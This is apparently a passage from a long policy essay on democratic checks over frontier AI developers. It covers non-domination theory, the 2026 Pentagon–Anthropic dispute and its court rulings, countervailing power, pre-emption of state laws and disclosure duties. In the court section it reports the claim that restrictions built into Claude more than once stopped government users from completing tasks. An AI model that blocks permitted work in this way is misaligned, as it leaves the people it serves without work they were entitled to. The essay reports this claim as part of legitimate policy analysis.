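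Hamilton's political examples are stronger. Before an important Turkish election, X censored some content because the country's leaders demanded it, and the people affected had no authority over the executives who agreed. Hamilton argues that no single country can hold multinational companies fully to account, so he calls for supranational institutions. This argument applies even more clearly to biological weapons, since an epidemic would spread beyond the country that had approved the model.

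Aytac thinks Pettit draws too sharp a line between private and public domination. A private company that can restrict people's political speech dominates them as citizens, which Aytac calls *quasi-public* domination. This power also makes the state a less reliable protector, because a company that influences how citizens debate and protest also influences the government that is supposed to restrain it.

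In the later paper *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac warns that extensive government regulation could create another concentration of power. He proposes "Citizen Boards of Governance" made up of randomly chosen citizens, who would hear opposing experts and make binding decisions about the algorithms that rank posts and search results. Random selection would stop a permanent elite from forming. Each board would deal with only one issue, because several at once would overwhelm non-specialists.

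That limit makes the idea harder to apply to frontier AI, where one release may raise problems in biology, cybersecurity and automated research. A citizens' board might do better with a narrower decision, such as how much of a particular risk the public should tolerate. In *What is the Point of Social Media?*, Aytac also proposes changing directors' legal duties so that social media companies exist to maintain a democratic public sphere instead of to make profits. Directors would then owe the public a legally enforceable duty, so the public would not have to rely on their goodwill.

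### The probability objection

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that non-domination is a separate kind of freedom. They think it is an obscure name for security against interference, and that what matters is how probable the interference is. On this view, if a careful company would almost certainly never release a catastrophic model, the public would lose almost no freedom by relying on it. A clumsy regulator might even make harmful interference more likely.

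Republicans reply that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely. A master's slaves would be safer if he became kinder or if the law restrained him, but only the law would reduce his power over them. Pettit also distinguishes between what might happen and what an existing agent is able to do. Some start-up might one day be able to endanger millions of people, which gives them a reason to worry about the future. A developer that already has a model that dangerous is able to endanger them now, so it already has power over them, even if it is very unlikely to use it.

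This reply shows that domination is a different complaint from danger, but not that it is a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats republican freedom as one good among others. When a mistake could kill millions, someone might sensibly prefer a very safe company that answers to nobody over an accountable regulator that makes more mistakes. But nobody can be sure a company will stay cautious under a new chief executive or after a rival's launch. An outside check would protect people against that uncertainty as well as domination.

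The political philosophers Niko Kolodny and Thomas Simpson argue that if the public is strong enough to control the state, it can itself dominate any individual. Pettit answers that the public can act together only in the ways that its procedures allow. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can collectively avoid collisions, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, voters can remove a government without gaining the power to persecute a neighbour. This is a good answer about voters, but it does not extend to an agency that has its own staff and can make new plans. Howard's fear of an all-powerful licensing board is therefore still a reason to limit what the agency can do.

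### Is imposing a risk interference?

Releasing a dangerous model may not count as interference in Pettit's sense. In his 1996 account, interference had to be a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. Hamilton describes a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat, which spoils the other passenger's plans without doing her an injustice. A developer does not release a model to harm people who rely on the electricity grid. If someone else uses the model to attack the grid, the attacker is the one who interferes.

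Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that imposing a risk can be domination even if no harm follows. They discuss Chandler, Arizona, where residents threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was operating on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked "if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family had grounds for complaint even though it was unharmed, because the people running the trial had decided, without a proper check, what the residents could safely do, and the residents had little power to avoid or contest the decision.

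Pettit's recent work partly supports them. He now counts raising the probability of a cost as a way of replacing an option, and he lists the power to act with "negligent indifference" to other people's interests among the private powers that law should limit. But he also holds that agents who do not know they have the means to interfere lack the power to do so. This oddly implies that a company that never tested its model for a dangerous ability would not dominate anyone through that ability.

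The domination argument is most convincing after a developer has found signs of danger, as OpenAI did with Astra, because the company then knowingly decides whether other people will bear the risk. For undiscovered dangers, a better argument for regulation is the simpler one that the company is gambling with other people's safety.

### Users can leave, but bystanders cannot

Being free to refuse a company's products does not fully protect people from its power, although companies can offer this as a defence. Hamilton argues that avoiding Google's data collection would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet. People who quit social media also still live under politicians whom other users helped to elect. With AI models, switching providers is difficult too because, as Stanger points out, users cannot transfer the history and corrections they have built up with one provider to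 a rival. She would let them take this information with them, much as people keep their phone number when they change carrier.

This would give users more power over AI companies but would not help bystanders. The family in Chandler could not protect its son by refusing to ride in a self-driving taxi. Competition between companies may even make bystanders less safe if customers leave the more cautious company for one that releases its models sooner.

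### Which rules the theory supports

Pettit's theory favours rules that would still protect people if the company's leaders or the government's officials became less well-meaning. These include legal duties that companies cannot waive or rewrite, and a right to sue for people the companies endanger. Regulators would have to publish their standards and treat similar companies alike, and independent courts would hear challenges from bystanders as well as developers. Under these conditions an agency could have the power to block a model, because republican theorists like Pettit object to such power only when nobody can effectively control or contest it.

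The theory rules out voluntary promises and company-run oversight boards as substitutes for law, however sincere the people behind them are. It also rules out secret standards, and licences that officials can grant or withdraw as they please. It doesn't support Baker's plan to spread the most powerful models as widely as possible, either. Spreading them would make people less dependent on a few companies, but if a model let an ordinary attacker shut down a hospital, the patients would be at the mercy of many more people.

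The theory does not determine how much risk is acceptable. A legislature could accept more danger in return for faster medical progress. Citizens who thought this reckless would not be dominated, as long as they had an equal share in the decision and a real chance to reverse it.

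## What makes a check democratic: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Supporters of frontier AI regulation usually say they want democratic control over the companies, but a government decision can be democratic in one sense and undemocratic in another. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and both sides said they were defending democracy.

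### Four meanings of "democratic"

A decision can be democratic because elected officials or their appointees ordered it. It can also be democratic because a statute authorised it, meaning a legislature gave officials a particular power and set limits on it. On a third view, a decision is democratic if the people it affects have an effective chance to challenge it, as Pettit's idea of contestation requires. People also sometimes call a decision democratic because most of the public supports it.

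Suppose a mayor closes a restaurant the day after its owner criticises her on local radio. If the council lets mayors close restaurants only for poor hygiene, no law authorised the closure. The owner may not get a hearing until the business has failed. The town might still approve, perhaps because the restaurant was noisy. The mayor could then call the closure democratic because she was elected and the public supports it, but the owner would still have good reason to complain.

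### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and *lethal autonomous warfare*, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

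These limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI could reveal far more about Americans than lawmakers had foreseen, so a use might be legal but still dangerous. The judgement about reliability is technical, and Anthropic knows its product better than its customers do. It is less obvious why a company should make the second judgement, which is a political one about gaps in the law.

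### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening both to label the company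 a danger to national security and to treat it as essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

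Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the company received notice the next day. Officials usually give this label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

The only analysis behind the decision was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract. The Pentagon's own regulations assign that risk assessment to its head of intelligence. Michael wrote that Anthropic was a "hostile party" that might disable Claude during a military operation. Yet on 4 March, after the designation had been signed, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

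Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It went to a federal district court in San Francisco to challenge his use of the first, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

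### The August judgment

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as a reason to consider it a greater risk. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

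Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, by giving it no chance to respond before they acted. A response might have mattered because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and the company cannot reach or change a model once the military has installed it. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future versions, which the Pentagon tests before using.

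The 2010 statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks and found that it did not cover a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. The statute also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any such measures. The government conceded that no statute authorised his order to military contractors.

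The judgment still left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. Lin also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Anthropic's victory did not remove the label, because the judge had no authority over the designation under the 2018 Act. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported that Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

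### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The judges disagreed mainly about what the 2018 Act means. It covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that all of this implies bad intentions. The majority disagreed, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On this reading, a company's motives are irrelevant, and what counts is "*what*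 Anthropic does".

The majority also had practical concerns, observing that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is fair, but it is true of every leading AI model, and the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

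The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's campaigning and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the campaigning and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating. It excluded Anthropic only after the company refused the contract term. Katsas wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual," as quoted in Reason.

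Lin had looked at the same weeks and reached the opposite conclusion. The dates cannot settle who is right, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. The majority is right that officials had tolerated the company's views for two years. But a failed negotiation explains only why the Pentagon would drop a supplier, not why Hegseth would forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk, so it is harder to believe that the Pentagon designated Anthropic for refusing the term.

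Henderson thought the Act did not authorise the designation, so she did not address the free speech question. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers too strict would be a security risk. Her objection is serious because software companies routinely restrict how customers may use their products.

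On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects that the majority excused the lack of advance notice as a harmless error, and so left an American company with less protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

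The September decision did not overturn Lin's judgment, which rests on a different statute and comes from a court that the D.C. Circuit does not supervise. The government had appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who should set military policy?

There is a good argument behind Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations. Elected civilians are supposed to control the armed forces, and Congress, not a supplier, decides what surveillance is legal. If every leading AI company imposed the same two limits, a few executives would in effect have made a rule that no legislature had passed. The D.C. Circuit's majority similarly wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks.

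Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes a narrower case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security. But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael gave an example in a sworn statement. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander would understandably not want to wait for a supplier's permission during an operation.

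Refusing to sell something is different from vetoing its use. Anthropic could set contract terms only for Claude, and the Pentagon could buy from another company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the Anthropic talks collapsed. This argument would be weaker if one company's model were far ahead of the rest. The military might then have to accept that company's terms almost as if they were law, and officials could reasonably ask Congress for power to override them.

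A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can also go elsewhere, and Lin confirmed that the Pentagon was free to do so. Hegseth instead used powers that no ordinary customer has. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and one partner had replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. In Pettit's terms, the Secretary's power over a contractor in that position is uncontrolled, even if every Secretary uses it sparingly, because the contractor can set its own conditions only as long as the Secretary tolerates them.

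Opposition to the designation crossed party lines. The Clearinghouse's docket lists supporting briefs for Anthropic from 149 former judges, the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, joined another of these briefs. The only brief listed for the government is Thayer's.

### What the public would support

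Legal briefs are a poor guide to public opinion because they show what judges, companies and campaigners think. Hegseth claimed to speak for voters when he wrote that the President and "the American people alone" would decide the military's future. But nobody voted on the designation, and winning an election does not show that voters approve of everything the winner later does.

The polls that Austin cites do not settle the matter either. Majorities favored regulation and safety standards, which suggests that people want somebody to restrain AI companies. Someone who holds that view could still side with the Pentagon, because it was restraining a company, or with Anthropic, because it was defending a safety limit.

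The wording of a poll question about the dispute itself would probably decide the result. Many people would say no if asked whether a private company should overrule the military, and many of the same people might also say no if asked whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. These answers are consistent, but the first favours Hegseth and the second favours Amodei. A poll can therefore show support for a particular limit without showing who people think should have the power to set it.

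### Government control and democratic control

Hegseth's order to military contractors shows how far government control can be from democratic control. Hegseth, the President's appointee, issued it on the same day as the President's own order. But no statute authorised it, and the companies it affected had no chance to object beforehand. Anyone who thinks every order from an elected government is democratic must call this one democratic. Most supporters of AI regulation presumably would not, so they need to say which of the other standards a regulator must meet.

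Anthropic's limits do not meet these standards especially well either. No elected official wrote them, and people who disagreed with them had no way to change them. The company was within its rights, and its caution may have been wise, but Americans worried about surveillance were relying on the terms of a private contract. A statute banning the same uses would protect them even if Anthropic changed its mind or the Pentagon switched suppliers.

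Requiring a statute is not enough if its wording is loose. The D.C. Circuit's majority found authority for the designation in ordinary verbs such as "manipulate" and "deny", and a future law that let an agency act against "unsafe" developers could be read just as broadly. Legislators who want to limit an agency's power should specify what evidence it needs and what happens when officials skip a required step. Both statutes in this case contained procedural safeguards, but Lin treated failures to follow them as grounds for striking down the designation, while the D.C. Circuit's majority excused the lack of notice.

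The value of a right to challenge decisions also depends on who can use it and when. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once and won a temporary order within 17 days of suing. A small supplier facing the same ultimatum might have given in by the deadline. The people with the most at stake in the two limits, those the military might watch or target, were not parties to either case.

Opponents of regulation can reasonably cite the dispute as evidence of how officials might treat an AI company that displeases them. But Hegseth did not need an AI safety law to act against Anthropic. He used purchasing statutes that Congress passed in 2010 and 2018 to address other dangers. Rejecting new regulation would leave those powers in place and leave AI companies as unaccountable as before for their decisions about catastrophic risk.

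## Countervailing power: several checks instead of one

A carefully written statute limits what an agency can do to an AI company, but the agency may still fail to restrain the company because it lacks staff or because the president doesn't want it to act. One safeguard is to have several bodies restrain the company, so that the public doesn't depend on any one of them. This is a form of *countervailing power*, which is power that develops on its own or that people build to offset the power of an organisation on the other side of a relationship.

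### Galbraith's idea

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, in *American Capitalism* (1952), used the term "countervailing power" to explain why a few huge firms could dominate American industry without ruining everyone who dealt with them. Textbooks of the time credited competition with protecting people. A firm in a perfectly competitive market has no real power, because it loses workers if it cuts wages and customers if it raises prices (Reisman, *Countervailing Power*, 1980). Many American industries no longer worked like that, but Galbraith argued that strong customers and suppliers often restrained large firms where rivals did not. A national grocery chain could force food producers to lower their wholesale prices, and a union could do something similar for workers.

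Competition comes from firms on the same side of a market, while countervailing power comes from the people and organisations that deal with them. For example, Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers, whereas an insurer could exercise countervailing power by refusing to cover OpenAI until the company improves its security.

Countervailing power also differs from non-domination. Pettit's theory sets a standard for judging whether people are free, and the mechanism Galbraith describes may or may not meet it. The insurer, for example, might make the public much safer, but the public would have no more control over it than over OpenAI.

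The standard criticism is that two strong parties may share the gains and leave everyone else worse off. The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not shown why a powerful buyer would remove a monopolist's profits instead of taking a share of them. A grocery chain that wins a discount can keep the savings instead of lowering its prices. The American Antitrust Institute's *Countervailing Power* (2024) goes further and calls the remedy "a cure worse than the disease", because both sides can gain by excluding rivals and charging consumers more. Galbraith conceded that countervailing power stops working in an inflationary boom, when an employer can grant a union's wage demand and pass the cost on to customers.

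This criticism applies most directly to businesses that bargain with each other, and less to a court, which has nothing to sell. But an agency that wants a new model for military use and the company selling it could both gain from an early release while bystanders bear the risk. In the extreme case, the company and the state merge. A useful check therefore needs interests that differ from the company's and enough power to insist on them.

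### Building a check by law

Galbraith thought private power gives people an incentive to organise against it. That is plausible for workers in one factory, who know each other and can see what a wage rise would be worth. People who might die in an AI-assisted epidemic cannot know in advance that they will be among the victims, and they have no product or labour to withhold, so a check on their behalf is unlikely to arise on its own.

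*Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), by the legal scholars Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs, argues that legislators should make it easier for tenants, debtors and low-paid workers to form lasting organisations. The law could give these groups steady funding and information, places to meet, protection from retaliation, and a right to bargain with the landlords, lenders or officials they face.

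Andrias and Sachs write about political inequality, not AI safety, but legislators could borrow their method. A frontier AI law might fund an association of hospitals and electricity companies and give it the right to see developers' incident reports and to object before a risky release. Unlike scattered patients, the association would have lawyers and a reason to read the reports. But it would mainly represent its members, whose interests overlap only partly with everyone else's.

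### The narrow corridor

Public power can also grow too strong. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a capable state and a society able to control it. They call a state too weak to protect people from local bosses or armed groups the Absent Leviathan, and one too strong for society to restrain the Despotic Leviathan. Free countries occupy the corridor between the two and stay there only if state and society keep pace with each other.

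In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply this framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. They argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Officials could use it to watch people far more thoroughly and to automate decisions that civil servants now make with their own judgement. Or private groups with AGI could become so capable that the state would lose its authority over them. They recommend technical safeguards, human oversight inside agencies, and rules that officials can adapt as the technology changes.

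Frontier developers are part of the "society" that is supposed to restrain the state, but they can also overpower the rest of society. A government can therefore be too weak to oversee them and still have too much power over them. In 2026, the federal testing body CAISI was short of money, while the Secretary of War had powers strong enough to threaten Anthropic's business. Making the government stronger in general would not correct that imbalance.

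### Who could restrain a frontier developer

At least eight kinds of body could offset a developer's power, and each has different tools.

| Body | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Write legal duties, question executives under oath, set agencies' budgets | Needs a majority and moves slowly |
| Agency | Write detailed rules, collect reports, and suspend a model if a statute allows it | Depends on the executive for its leaders and often lacks expertise |
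| States | Pass their own laws and sue through their attorneys general | Congress can override them |
| Courts | Award damages and overturn unlawful orders | Act only when someone brings a case |
| Auditors | Inspect confidential records and report what they find | May depend on the company for fees or access |
| Insurers | Raise premiums or refuse cover until safeguards improve | Have little data on rare disasters and cannot cover the largest ones |
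| Employees | Notice problems early, warn others, refuse work or resign | Risk their jobs and may own shares in the company |
| Rivals | Win over customers and staff, and expose flaws in a competitor's model | May profit from moving faster themselves |

Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes at length the writer Alex Chalmers, who sees an advantage in having many overseers because companies would have to "satisfy many masters rather than capturing one regulator". Chalmers would give much of the work to professional bodies, universities and open-source communities, each governing the uses of AI it understands best. But he concedes that such bodies cannot change the fact that a handful of companies make the most powerful models. He thinks states must coordinate on the security of those models and on thresholds for dangerous abilities, the areas where catastrophic risk mostly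 falls.

### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose three checks each catch 60% of a developer's dangerous mistakes. If they fail independently, a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The first check lets through 40% of the mistakes, the second lets through 40% of those, and the third 40% of what remains:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

Suppose three checks each miss 40% of mistakes. If the checks are independent, only 6.4% of the mistakes get past all three. But if all three rely on the same safety tests, which the company ran itself, they catch and miss the same mistakes, so 40% still get through, as they would with one check. Adding seven more checks that rely on the same test results would not help, whereas two independent checks would cut the figure to 16%.

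Real checks are usually only partly independent. Suppose a shared blind spot hides 10% of mistakes from every check, and the checks work independently on the rest. If each still catches 60% of all mistakes, it must catch two-thirds of those outside the blind spot. Together, the three checks miss about 13%, twice as many as fully independent checks would. Adding more checks can't bring that figure below 10%, so a legislature would do better to give one of the existing bodies its own source of information, such as the right to run its own tests.

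Extra checks can also delay more safe models. If three independent bodies can each block a release, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, together they delay about 27% of them. This is a reason to give most bodies weaker powers, such as publishing a warning or suing after harm occurs, and to let very few block a release.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, shows how hard independence is to achieve. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules and license independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess the largest developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days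 and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Courts could review the order, Congress would receive a copy, and state attorneys general could sue over breaches of the reporting and verification duties.

Several of these checks depend on the Secretary, who would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the verifiers, and would also decide what to do with the verifiers' warnings. A Secretary who wanted American models released as fast as possible could weaken all three stages. The courts are more independent, but the bill provides a hearing only for a developer that objects to an order. The summary mentions no equivalent hearing for people who think the Secretary should have issued an order.

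### The states as a separate centre of power

The president cannot dismiss a state's governor or attorney general, so a state can keep enforcing its law when federal officials lose interest. California, New York and Illinois have adopted mild laws on frontier AI safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that laws close to existing industry practice had passed, while the most demanding proposals had failed.

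The practical argument for one federal standard is that even similar state laws can conflict. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that laws based on training computation must define what counts towards the total. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway. If two states count this computation differently, the same model could be covered by one law but not the other, even if both laws set the same threshold.

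A second argument, reported by Salib (2025) in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, concerns democracy. Dean Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein worry that one state's view of acceptable risk "may not be representative of the country as a whole". A Californian law may shape the models Texans use, even though Texans cannot vote in California. This objection is strong against a state law that bans a model outright, but weaker against one that makes a company publish its safety plans, since Texans can read them too.

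Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation but opposes pre-empting state safety laws. He argues that the first such law cannot create a patchwork, because there is nothing for it to conflict with. Other states can copy it more easily than they can write their own, and Congress can still step in if the laws diverge. Writing in June 2025, he also thought a federal safety law was unlikely soon, so a ban on state laws would leave the country with no safety law.

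Much of this has held up. Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December 2026, and the states did converge. OpenAI, itself a frontier developer, praises California, New York and Illinois in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for agreeing on core elements such as published risk assessments and incident reports. It calls its plan to copy such laws into a federal statute "reverse federalism". Salib did not foresee how far attitudes in Washington would change. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026, not Justin Bullock) describes a "remarkable shift" in the Trump administration's statements about AI risk after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

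State checks are not fully independent of federal ones, however. State and federal regulators may both rely on what the company discloses, and the same people can lobby both governments. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the White House also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states including Florida and Utah.

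### Where federal pre-emption stands

Congress rejected pre-emption of state AI laws twice in 2025. In the summer, senators voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill, and in December Congress left it out of the annual defence bill (Axios, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025). President Trump had demanded "one Federal Standard" in November (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026), and after the second defeat he turned to executive power.

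Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

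In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, objects that the framework would override state laws, create no new regulator and protect developers from liability. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the Commission has no such authority.

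These moves may have had some effect without a court victory. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which was aimed mainly at algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. But MacCleery reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked against the original, so the federal lawsuit may not have been the deciding factor. By June, other states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

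As of late November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the states' frontier safety laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for children or states' own purchasing rules. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in their summary.

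Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, shares the worry about timing that Khan raised about OpenAI's blueprint, and adds that the states would lose these powers permanently. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, identifies a worse possibility. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, perhaps as a violation of free speech, the ban on state rules could survive because nothing ties it to the new federal duties. The country would then have neither the federal rules nor the state ones. The commentary suggests that one extra sentence linking the ban to the federal duties would solve the problem.

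On 19 November, Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, called instead for *floor pre-emption*, in which federal law sets a minimum and states can keep laws that protect people more. The July bill's pre-emption is a ceiling in the three areas it covers, because states could add nothing to the federal requirements. A floor would keep the states as an independent check but would bring back some of the patchwork of state laws that companies dislike. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective, which would be difficult if a state required faster incident reports but fewer audits. A company could spend years in court arguing that federal law should override the state's.

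Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a federal floor more likely, but President Trump could veto a bill that sets one. Jung argues that any pre-emption will need support from both parties.

### What antitrust and worker representation could add

Antitrust law could stop a leading developer from buying its rivals or monopolizing the supply of advanced chips. That would preserve a choice of suppliers, which helps outsiders bargain. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, for example, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. But antitrust law doesn't set how much risk developers may impose on bystanders. Five competing developers could each release dangerous models, and strict enforcement could even prevent them from agreeing to slow down together.

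Employees are better placed to judge that risk. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, thinks whistleblower protection is too weak a way to use their knowledge, since companies can offset it with generous departure packages and non-disclosure agreements. The FRONTIER Act does not include even that protection. Ferreras proposes that two chambers govern each company, one representing investors and the other workers. Together they would appoint the top managers, and either could veto a major strategic decision. This goes further than the German system, in which workers elect half the supervisory board of some large companies but the chair, who represents the investors, breaks ties.

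A workers' chamber could stop a release before any outsider had heard of the model, but its members might not want to. AI company employees often own shares, and in November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the CEO it had just dismissed. Bystanders would also have no vote in either chamber.

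## Disclosure duties: giving the public the means to judge

A law that requires an AI company to publish its safety tests lets the public, which has no vote inside the company, see some of what the company knows. The company still decides whether to release a model, but other people can act on what they learn. A hospital can buy from a rival with better results. A legislator can cite the tests when proposing a stricter law, and an attorney general can compare the company's promises with its conduct and sue if they differ.

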